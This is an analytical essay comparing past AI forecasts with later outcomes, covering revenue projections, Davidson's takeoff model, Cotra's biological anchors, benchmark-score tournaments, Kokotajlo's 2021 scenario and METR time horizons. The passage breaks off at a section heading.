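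Most of the error came from ChatGPT. OpenAI made its pitch before it charged anyone to use the chatbot, when its income came from developers who paid to use its models in their own products. Alan Cowen, the head of the startup Hume AI, told Dastin and colleagues that he thought OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a demo and a way to collect free feedback, not as a business. ChatGPT accounted for $2.7 billion of the $3.7 billion for 2024. Other businesses that used OpenAI's technology accounted for the remaining $1 billion, the same amount OpenAI had forecast for the whole company. The match may be a coincidence, since the press reports didn't break the forecast down by product.

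In August 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue* (2023) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's revenue would exceed $1 billion over the next 12 months. The company was already bringing in more than $80 million a month, so the forecast implied almost no growth. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI was ahead of the figures it had given shareholders. By August 2024, monthly revenue had reached $300 million. If it grew steadily in between, OpenAI's revenue for those 12 months was about $2.1 billion.

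Anthropic's forecast from the same year was more accurate. In December 2023, Reuters, again citing The Information, reported that Anthropic expected annualized revenue of more than $850 million by the end of 2024. Anthropic later said its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome | Forecast against outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
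| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue in 2023 | $200 million | at least $700 million | at least 3.5 times too low |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 times too low |
| OpenAI, August 2023 | Revenue over the next 12 months | more than $1 billion | about $2.1 billion | about 2 times too low |
| Anthropic, December 2023 | Run rate at the end of 2024 | more than $850 million | about $1 billion | 1.2 times too low |
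| OpenAI, September 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | about $12 billion | about right |

The last forecast was made too late to count as early, but it shows how well OpenAI predicted its revenue after a year and a half of subscription sales. The outcome is estimated from annualized revenue, which OpenAI's chief financial officer put at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News. Steady growth between those levels implies about $12 billion of booked revenue in 2025.

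### Market forecasts

Forecasts for the whole AI market are harder to score because the total depends on what one counts. In June 2023, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that generative AI revenue would rise from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032, or 42% a year. It counted hardware, software, services and advertising. OpenAI, the best-known developer of language models, had revenue of $28 million in 2022, less than a thousandth of Bloomberg's figure for that year.

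Constant growth of 42% a year would give about $115 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $195 billion on accelerators alone that year, so a constant-growth forecast would have been well short even without counting software. But faster early growth could lead to the same figure for 2032, and 2032 is still six years away.

Davidson consulted several estimates for his model that put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion and suggested it was doubling about every two years. He wrote in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he didn't know how reliable these figures were or how their publishers had calculated them. Because estimates of the market's current size differed tenfold, a forecast of its future size means little unless it defines the market.

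### Revenue in 2026

The 2026 figures are larger but less certain. On August 13, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about that figure. Growth of 75% in less than seven weeks would be extraordinary even for OpenAI, so the two reports may define revenue differently, or one may be wrong.

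Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In the spring, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. That means they roughly tripled in three months.

According to the reports, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was $105 billion to $135 billion in the summer of 2026. All known forecasts that either company made before 2024 were far lower, but they were for earlier years.

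### What AI is worth in Davidson's model

In Davidson's model, AI's abilities are worth the wages that people earn for the tasks it takes over. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers. AI that did 1% of their work would be worth about $500 billion a year, and AI that did 20% about $10 trillion.

He also estimated the second figure another way. If AI does 20% of tasks, the people who did them can move to the other 80%, which gives each remaining task 25% more workers (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25). With enough additional equipment, output also rises by about 25%, or more than $20 trillion. This overstates the gain because much work is physical, but it leaves out the benefit of AI doing its tasks better or in greater quantity than people did. The two estimates differ by a factor of about two, which is a fair indication of how rough they are.

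In the model, wake-up occurs when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Davidson guessed this would happen around 2034. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the model, gives a distribution of dates for wake-up and a median AGI date of 2045 for that version.

The next table compares the model's growth rates before and after wake-up with estimates of the actual rates. The rates before wake-up are the interactive model's settings, and those after it come from Davidson's written report, converted from continuous to yearly growth.

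| Spending | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Estimated growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run | 1.9 times a year | 2.6 times a year, later 1.25 | 2.4 times a year since 2016 |
| Computing hardware worldwide | 1.23 times a year | 1.25 times a year | 2.5 for accelerators (2023–2025), 1.05 for all chips (2022–2024) |

In the model, wake-up mainly concentrates more of the world's chips in the largest training run and increases spending on research. It hardly changes total spending on hardware, because chip production limits it. Davidson would have been surprised by continuous growth above 40%, or about 1.5-fold a year.

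In the model, extra research improves chips slowly because progress depends on all the research ever done, and faster growth in the yearly budget adds only gradually to that total. Davidson calculated that it could take more than ten years for computation per dollar to improve at the new rate. He worried that this made the model too conservative, because research budgets start growing faster at wake-up but can't jump.

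### Investment before revenue

Investors put money into AI before it was worth $3 trillion a year. If each 1% of the world's cognitive work is worth $500 billion a year, OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2023 corresponds to about 0.003% of that work, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 corresponds to 0.2–0.3%. By then the four largest data-center companies planned to spend about $725 billion in one year, several times the two developers' combined revenue.

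Revenue understates what AI can do, however. Other companies sell AI too, and customers presumably get more value from it than they pay. The model's threshold also counts tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not any firm uses it for them. So current revenue doesn't rule out that AI could already do 6% of cognitive tasks. But for the two companies' sales to represent $3 trillion of value, customers would have to gain more than $20 for every dollar they spend, and in 2023, when the boom in chip sales began, they would have had to gain far more.

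One explanation is that wake-up came early, at a lower level of automation than Davidson assumed. His written report allows for this, saying that wake-up would come at the latest when AI produces tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much sooner, as "impressive demos" reveal what AI could do. ChatGPT fits that description well. The model's 6% rule is a cruder version of the same idea.

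But a lower threshold would not have produced a wake-up in 2023. Davidson's central estimate is that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The model derives the computation for easier levels of automation by dividing that number:

- AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP.
- AI that can do 6%, the level of wake-up, takes about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
- AI that can do any new tasks at all takes 10³⁰ FLOP.

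If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, GPT-4's training run was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in these units and Grok 4's to about 1.2 × 10²⁹. Both are below the last line. In the model, therefore, the systems that set off the boom could not automate anything, and even a threshold just above zero would have been reached only after Grok 4. An earlier wake-up also requires assuming that useful AI needs less computation.

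The model's date for wake-up depends on another questionable assumption. The model works downward from AGI, so changing the estimated difficulty of the hardest tasks also changes the estimate for the easiest ones. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more computation but AI able to do 20% of tasks needs the same as before. The computation for 5% of tasks then falls by a factor of about 12, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier. There is no obvious reason why harder research problems should make routine office work easier to automate.

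Much of the error in the date still comes from the growth rates. In July 2025, Grok 4's effective compute was about one-fortieth of the wake-up level. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that level in early 2027, seven years before Davidson's guess. Even then, investment would have risen several years before the wake-up.

### What investors expected

The other explanation is that investors acted on what they expected AI to earn later, which the model doesn't include. In late 2022, a sale of existing shares valued OpenAI at $20 billion. The Decoder estimated that this was at least 500 times OpenAI's revenue, and the company's actual revenue that year puts it at about 700 times. Buyers at that price were paying for revenue they expected in the future.

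Investors also disagreed about the same technology. Dastin and colleagues reported that some large venture-capital firms declined to invest in 2022 because they doubted that OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. Microsoft was considering a larger stake at the time. All of them could see roughly what the models could do, so a single threshold of model ability doesn't explain why only some invested.

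Since then, OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its valuation, and much of the growth that early investors were paying for has happened. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is 70 times its 2022 valuation, but only 20 to 35 times its annualized revenue, depending on which revenue report is right.

Suppliers build data centers under contracts based on such expectations, before customers have paid for anything. Anthropic's five largest agreements for future capacity could cost it an average of $103 billion a year, well above its annualized revenue of $65 billion. A supplier that builds for Anthropic therefore relies on Anthropic's sales continuing to rise. In Davidson's model, wake-up depends on what AI can automate, and the model doesn't include contracts based on expected sales.

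The order of events fits this explanation better than the model's, although the two overlap because investors based their expectations partly on demos. If revenue disappointed, investors who rely on future sales would cut their spending, while investors in the model, once they have woken up to AI's potential, would still increase theirs as fast as chip production allows. This difference hasn't really been tested, because revenue has so far exceeded most of the forecasts.

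### Adoption by firms

Most firms have responded to AI more slowly than investors. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

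Davidson expected a delay of this kind, although his model leaves it out. He wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that new technologies such as computers typically take decades to affect economic growth noticeably. A job's tasks depend on each other, so a firm usually has to reorganize the work before a machine can take over some of them. He expected the share of tasks AI could do to rise from 20% to more than 95% in about three years, and the share it actually did to take about ten years to rise by the same amount.

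He also gave a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it became capable of disempowering humanity. This could happen if adoption is slow, or if developers use their best systems for AI research instead of selling them.

### Forecasts of wider economic effects

The best-known early forecast of AI's effect on output came from the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that generative AI could automate the equivalent of 18% of the world's work and eventually raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. They thought it could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of labor productivity (output per hour worked) in the United States.

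By Davidson's wage calculation, automating 18% of the world's work would be worth about $9 trillion, which is similar to Briggs and Kodnani's estimate, but the two differ on timing. Briggs and Kodnani spread their productivity gain over the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, and they gave no firm date for that. With 22% of American firms using AI, one can reasonably argue that the ten years haven't started. If so, no data from 2023 to 2026 could show that the forecast was wrong.

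National statistics would be a weak test even if the ten years had begun. American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A full 1.5-point gain would stand out after several years, but the smaller gain expected from partial adoption might not. Spending on data centers also adds to output even if using them makes no one more productive, so a rise in growth during a construction boom is poor evidence for the forecast.

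Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A forecast of the economic effect based on coding activity alone would have been much too high.

Davidson treated much larger effects as signs of a transformation. He proposed measuring the speed of AI's economic impact by the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. World growth has stayed near 3% since 2023, below the 5% where that measure starts. He also warned that such economic signs might appear only long after AI had acquired dangerous abilities.

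## Scores on capability tests

AI affects national statistics slowly, but researchers can test a new model within days. Test scores also provide a check on the forecasts that is independent of spending and computation, because a forecaster can correctly predict how much computation a developer will use and still misjudge what the resulting model can do. Cotra's original figures, for example, imply a 2025 training run whose computation is within a factor of 1.25 of Grok 4's, but no one could have used them to predict how many mathematics problems the model would solve. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 wouldn't have helped much, because they predict how well a model guesses the next token, and forecasters had no reliable way to convert that into an exam score.

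### The tournament's four AI tests

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of these were about the abilities of AI systems. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce each answer itself. MMLU, the exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, has multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was when an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This happened in July 2025.

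The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group assigned to the outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures for the first three tests may be the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, 50% would mean the median forecast was exactly right, and both groups expected scores lower than the actual ones, though the experts were nearly right about QuALITY.

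The four outcomes were related, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which greatly exaggerates how surprising the results were. Treating the four as a single event gives about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 4 for the experts. The right figures lie somewhere between these extremes, and the experts did better by either method.

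Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount. Participants who scored better on the resolved questions did not have consistently different views of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the results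 give little guidance on whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Extending a trend in test scores

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend. The comparison with the trend covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores well.

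The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% around the middle of 2023, and an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% gives about 96% for the same date. Both are much too high, since the best eligible score by then was 69.6%. Fitting the S-shaped curve to the scores of mid-2022 and mid-2023 instead gives about 89% for the end of 2024, compared with more than 99% from the earlier pair. The forecast depends heavily on which scores are used, and participants in 2022 had seen only the first jump. Predicting no change would also have been wrong, since the score passed 50% well before 2024.

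### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had run a similar contest in 2021, a year before the tournament. His research group paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognizing actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the model.

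| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges, but progress on altered images was slower than they expected. The rewards were small, about $20 a question on average, but this probably doesn't explain the misses. Steinhardt had paid a group of experienced forecasters much more to predict the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 result was already around their 75th percentile for 2026.

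The 2022 forecast for MATH was so far off partly because of timing. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test because a day's difference hardly affects it. Forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and Minerva almost reached that score three years early.

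Some forecasters adjusted well after this. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared predictions from summer 2022 with the June 2023 scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. His own forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did marginally better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's participants predicted.

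*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2023 round as another general underestimate, and cites the two results' falling at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distribution. But a good forecast would be expected to have results that close to the middle. Only the Hypermind forecast for MMLU supports the claim.

Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he was right by luck. He had expected several improvements to add about 14 points to the MATH score, and it rose by 19. He guessed that the largest part, about eight points, came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. He had expected most of the other gains, but had forgotten that developers would use more training text as well as larger models.

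The tournament's superforecasters were slower to adjust. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt's explanation is that they missed the Minerva result, which some may not have had time to consider. They raised their forecasts in the later stage.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of researchers when AI will be able to do specific tasks. The combined forecast from its 2016 survey, published in a journal in 2018, was that AI would write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks better than people by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, about three years early, and the date for trucks has not yet arrived.

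*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, had put that date at 2060.

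The 13-year shift between forecasts made a year apart suggests that researchers found recent progress faster than they had expected. It also shows how uncertain such dates are. The milestones are harder to score than the tournament's questions because no one officially decides when AI has reached them. For example, two people could disagree about whether the same AI-built website counts.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022 to 2026

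People often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* as the most successful AI forecast of its time. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, assuming that his account of the earlier years had come true. He expected real events to diverge quickly from this scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "he got it all right" but lists several exceptions.

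The table compares some of his more specific claims with what happened.

| Year in the scenario | Claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year | GPT-4's cost about $40 million and took about three months |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | True of GPT-4's final run, since OpenAI earned at least $700 million in 2023 |
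| 2024 | No model is much bigger, and the largest run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | OpenAI and xAI each trained a model with perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Shortages continued |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | OpenAI's revenue rose about fivefold |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | The US imposed controls in 2022 |
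| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero roughly did so in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers have models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Largely true |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | True |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate political territories with their own censorship and propaganda | Did not happen |

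The scenario is most accurate about the order of events. Kokotajlo expected developers to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have the chatbots write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then combine the chatbots into systems that carry out tasks. Developers did all three at roughly the times he gave.

Kokotajlo was less accurate about how they would do it. He expected them to train assistants on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Cicero was also less of a success than it seemed, because its opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but is unsure because the people who run automated accounts don't publish their results.

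*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of that forecast's claims for 2022 to 2024. Across the three years, it marks 19 as correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share of correct claims falls from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The grader listed the prediction that 2024 would bring no bigger models and the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP among the most impressive. Both fit the models publicly available in 2024, but later estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, released in early 2025, make them look much less accurate.

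Kokotajlo based his cost estimates on Cotra's forecasts but assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than she expected. He expected each to cut the cost of training tenfold by 2025. His hardware figure is close to the 14-fold rise in computation per dollar between GPT-3 and Grok 4, but his figure for algorithms is well below most estimates of their progress. He still described the systems of 2025 fairly well. He worked mainly from what developers could do next with existing models, so an error in the rate of algorithmic progress affected his forecast less than Cotra's.

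### Remembering the successes

Kokotajlo's scenario is famous because it did well. If enough people write detailed scenarios, a few will match events closely even if no one has special insight, and readers will forget the others. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some forecasts that failed. For 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

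Alternatively, Kokotajlo may have written down what well-informed people already believed. Thane (2025) asks whether someone immersed in the AI discussions of 2021 would have found the scenario a slightly boring default. If so, Kokotajlo deserves less personal credit, but the forecast would be better evidence that following the field closely helps people make accurate forecasts, because a whole group would have been right.

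A forecaster's next prediction is a better test than the one that made them famous, because readers can choose it before they know the result. Kokotajlo's next major scenario was *AI 2027*, which he published with several colleagues in April 2025. His own organization, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This time he had overestimated the pace, though not by a large factor.

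The 2021 scenario is also incomplete. Kokotajlo later said he stopped at 2026 because AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. An assessment of his judgment based on the published years should also include that forecast, which can't be checked yet.

### What a high score means

Many AI tests are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training text. A model may then score well partly from memory. This could have inflated scores on MATH and MMLU, but it can't easily explain the IMO result, because the organizers write new problems every year. The superforecasters gave that result the lowest probability of the four.

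Questions about future events avoid the problem too, since no training text contains the answers. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Models that do very well on difficult exams can therefore still be worse than the best people at other intellectual work.

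Scores near 100% also can't show further improvement. One alternative is to forecast specific tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten such forecasts from the start of the year, including an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May but needed about 112,000 steps. Finishing the game is easy to verify, but comparing the model's play with a child's takes judgment.

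Four questions are also a small sample. A 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited in an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the tournament's result. Those questions covered many aspects of AI, and all of them resolved before the rapid gains on MATH and MMLU. The evidence for underestimation is therefore strongest for language models and mathematics since 2022, and does not extend to every AI forecast.

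### Whether later forecasts were still too low

In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began surveying people on their forecasts for 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score at the time was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% before the end of 2024, more than the median early respondent had expected by the end of 2025. Respondents who answered after o3 was announced gave much higher forecasts. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which makes the score less reliable.

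The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concludes from recent test results that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress. Broad panels thus seem to have the same tendency to underestimate as in 2022, while *AI 2027* shows that forecasters who expect very rapid progress can now overestimate it.

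## How much computation transformative AI would need

The amount of computation needed to train a transformative model is the hardest part of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts to check, because no one has trained such a model and tests show only what current AI systems can do. The systems that developers have trained since those forecasts still provide some evidence.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a median training requirement and a weight, which is her probability that the anchor's estimate is roughly correct. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

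| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as human DNA has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
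| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Some later accounts give different numbers. Epoch AI's summary weights short horizons at 15% and long ones at 20%, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution.

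The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar, and Cotra thought it far too low because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She multiplied the total by about 1,000. She also lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, which raised the median further, to 10²⁸ FLOP.

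To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10,000 FLOP a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The total leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to evolve in. Cotra gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough for transformative AI, assuming developers had suitable data and training environments.

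The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, but most of the weight is near the middle. Roughly half of the probability lies below 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only that anchor would barely change Cotra's forecast.

### How the horizon multiplies the requirement

In Cotra's formula, the computation needed for training is proportional to the effective horizon, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. This is because each training example has to last about that long.

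Cotra illustrated this with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed about 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, because people need hours of play to get good at a new game. By her scaling formula, such a model needs about 65 billion examples:

10¹¹ FLOP × 3,600 seconds × 65 billion examples ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With a horizon of one second, the same model would need only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

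The midpoints of her three horizon ranges are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Each is about 1,000 times the one before, which accounts for most of the difference between the three medians in the table.

Cotra's main reason to expect a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years.

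She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps that look promising, without waiting for the final result. Developers can break a long piece of reasoning into short steps and train the model on each. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota program reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. It did so mainly because its skill in short fights made up for mediocre strategy.

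The average horizon depends heavily on how many long examples the model needs. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training examples is used for the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder for the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the computation needed for training by about 150,000.

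### METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a measure with a similar name. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

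Astral Codex Ten argues that these results rule out Cotra's anchor with a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

But the two horizons are different quantities. Cotra's is a property of the training problem and determines how much computation training takes. It measures time by how much data the model processes. METR's describes what a finished model can do, using how long tasks take a person.

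A model can therefore have a short horizon in Cotra's sense and a long one in METR's. Predicting the next token has a horizon of about one second in Cotra's sense, yet models trained mostly this way can now finish tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, because it suggests that skills learned from short examples carry over to long tasks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers now also train models on longer problems, and a few of these can raise the average horizon a lot. If 1% of the examples last an hour and the rest last a second, the average is 37 seconds.

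The short-horizon anchor also hasn't been fully tested. Its median of 10³¹ FLOP is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute, assuming algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same, and found that METR's horizon grows roughly as the 0.45 power of training compute. At that rate, making METR's horizon 1,000 times longer would take about 4 million times as much effective compute, whereas in Cotra's formula a 1,000-fold longer horizon takes 1,000 times as much.

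If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, this relation implies that METR's horizon doubles about every eight months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. But *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. By this relation, effective compute would have had to grow about 500-fold a year to produce that pace. Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the faster doubling to models that use more computation while working on an answer.

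Whitfill and colleagues also projected that if OpenAI's spending on computation slows, a model would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. They started from the slower seven-month trend, so the 2033 date may be too late even if spending slows as they assume.

### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022, before METR published any of these measurements, Cotra gave more weight to short horizons and moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%.

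Her most important reason was that she had come to think a less capable model would be enough. In 2020, she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought a model would only need to automate most of the work of AI research, because it could then help develop the more capable ones. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would do it in one.

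The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. AI research consists largely of programming, for which there is a lot of training data, and results often come quickly. A model might do it well without being able to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra hadn't seen evidence that developers could train models to learn that efficiently without a lot of computation, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to. She therefore added an anchor for a language model of roughly brain size with a horizon of about one second, 32 times shorter than the midpoint of her short-horizon range.

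Her other reasons changed the date she forecast but not her estimate of the computation required. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar buys, and she now expected useful AI products to attract more money for research. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected.

A few developments suggested a later date. The Chinchilla result meant that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower to sell language models than she expected. She thought these reasons were much weaker than the ones for an earlier date.

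The case for the lower bar depends on how much researchers' time limits AI research. If computation limits experiments instead, automating the researchers would speed up progress much less. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, computation is the only input to algorithmic progress, so automated researchers would make no difference. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and in an appendix they use an estimate for OpenAI in which research labor has about twice the weight of computation.

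### Davidson's requirement and gap

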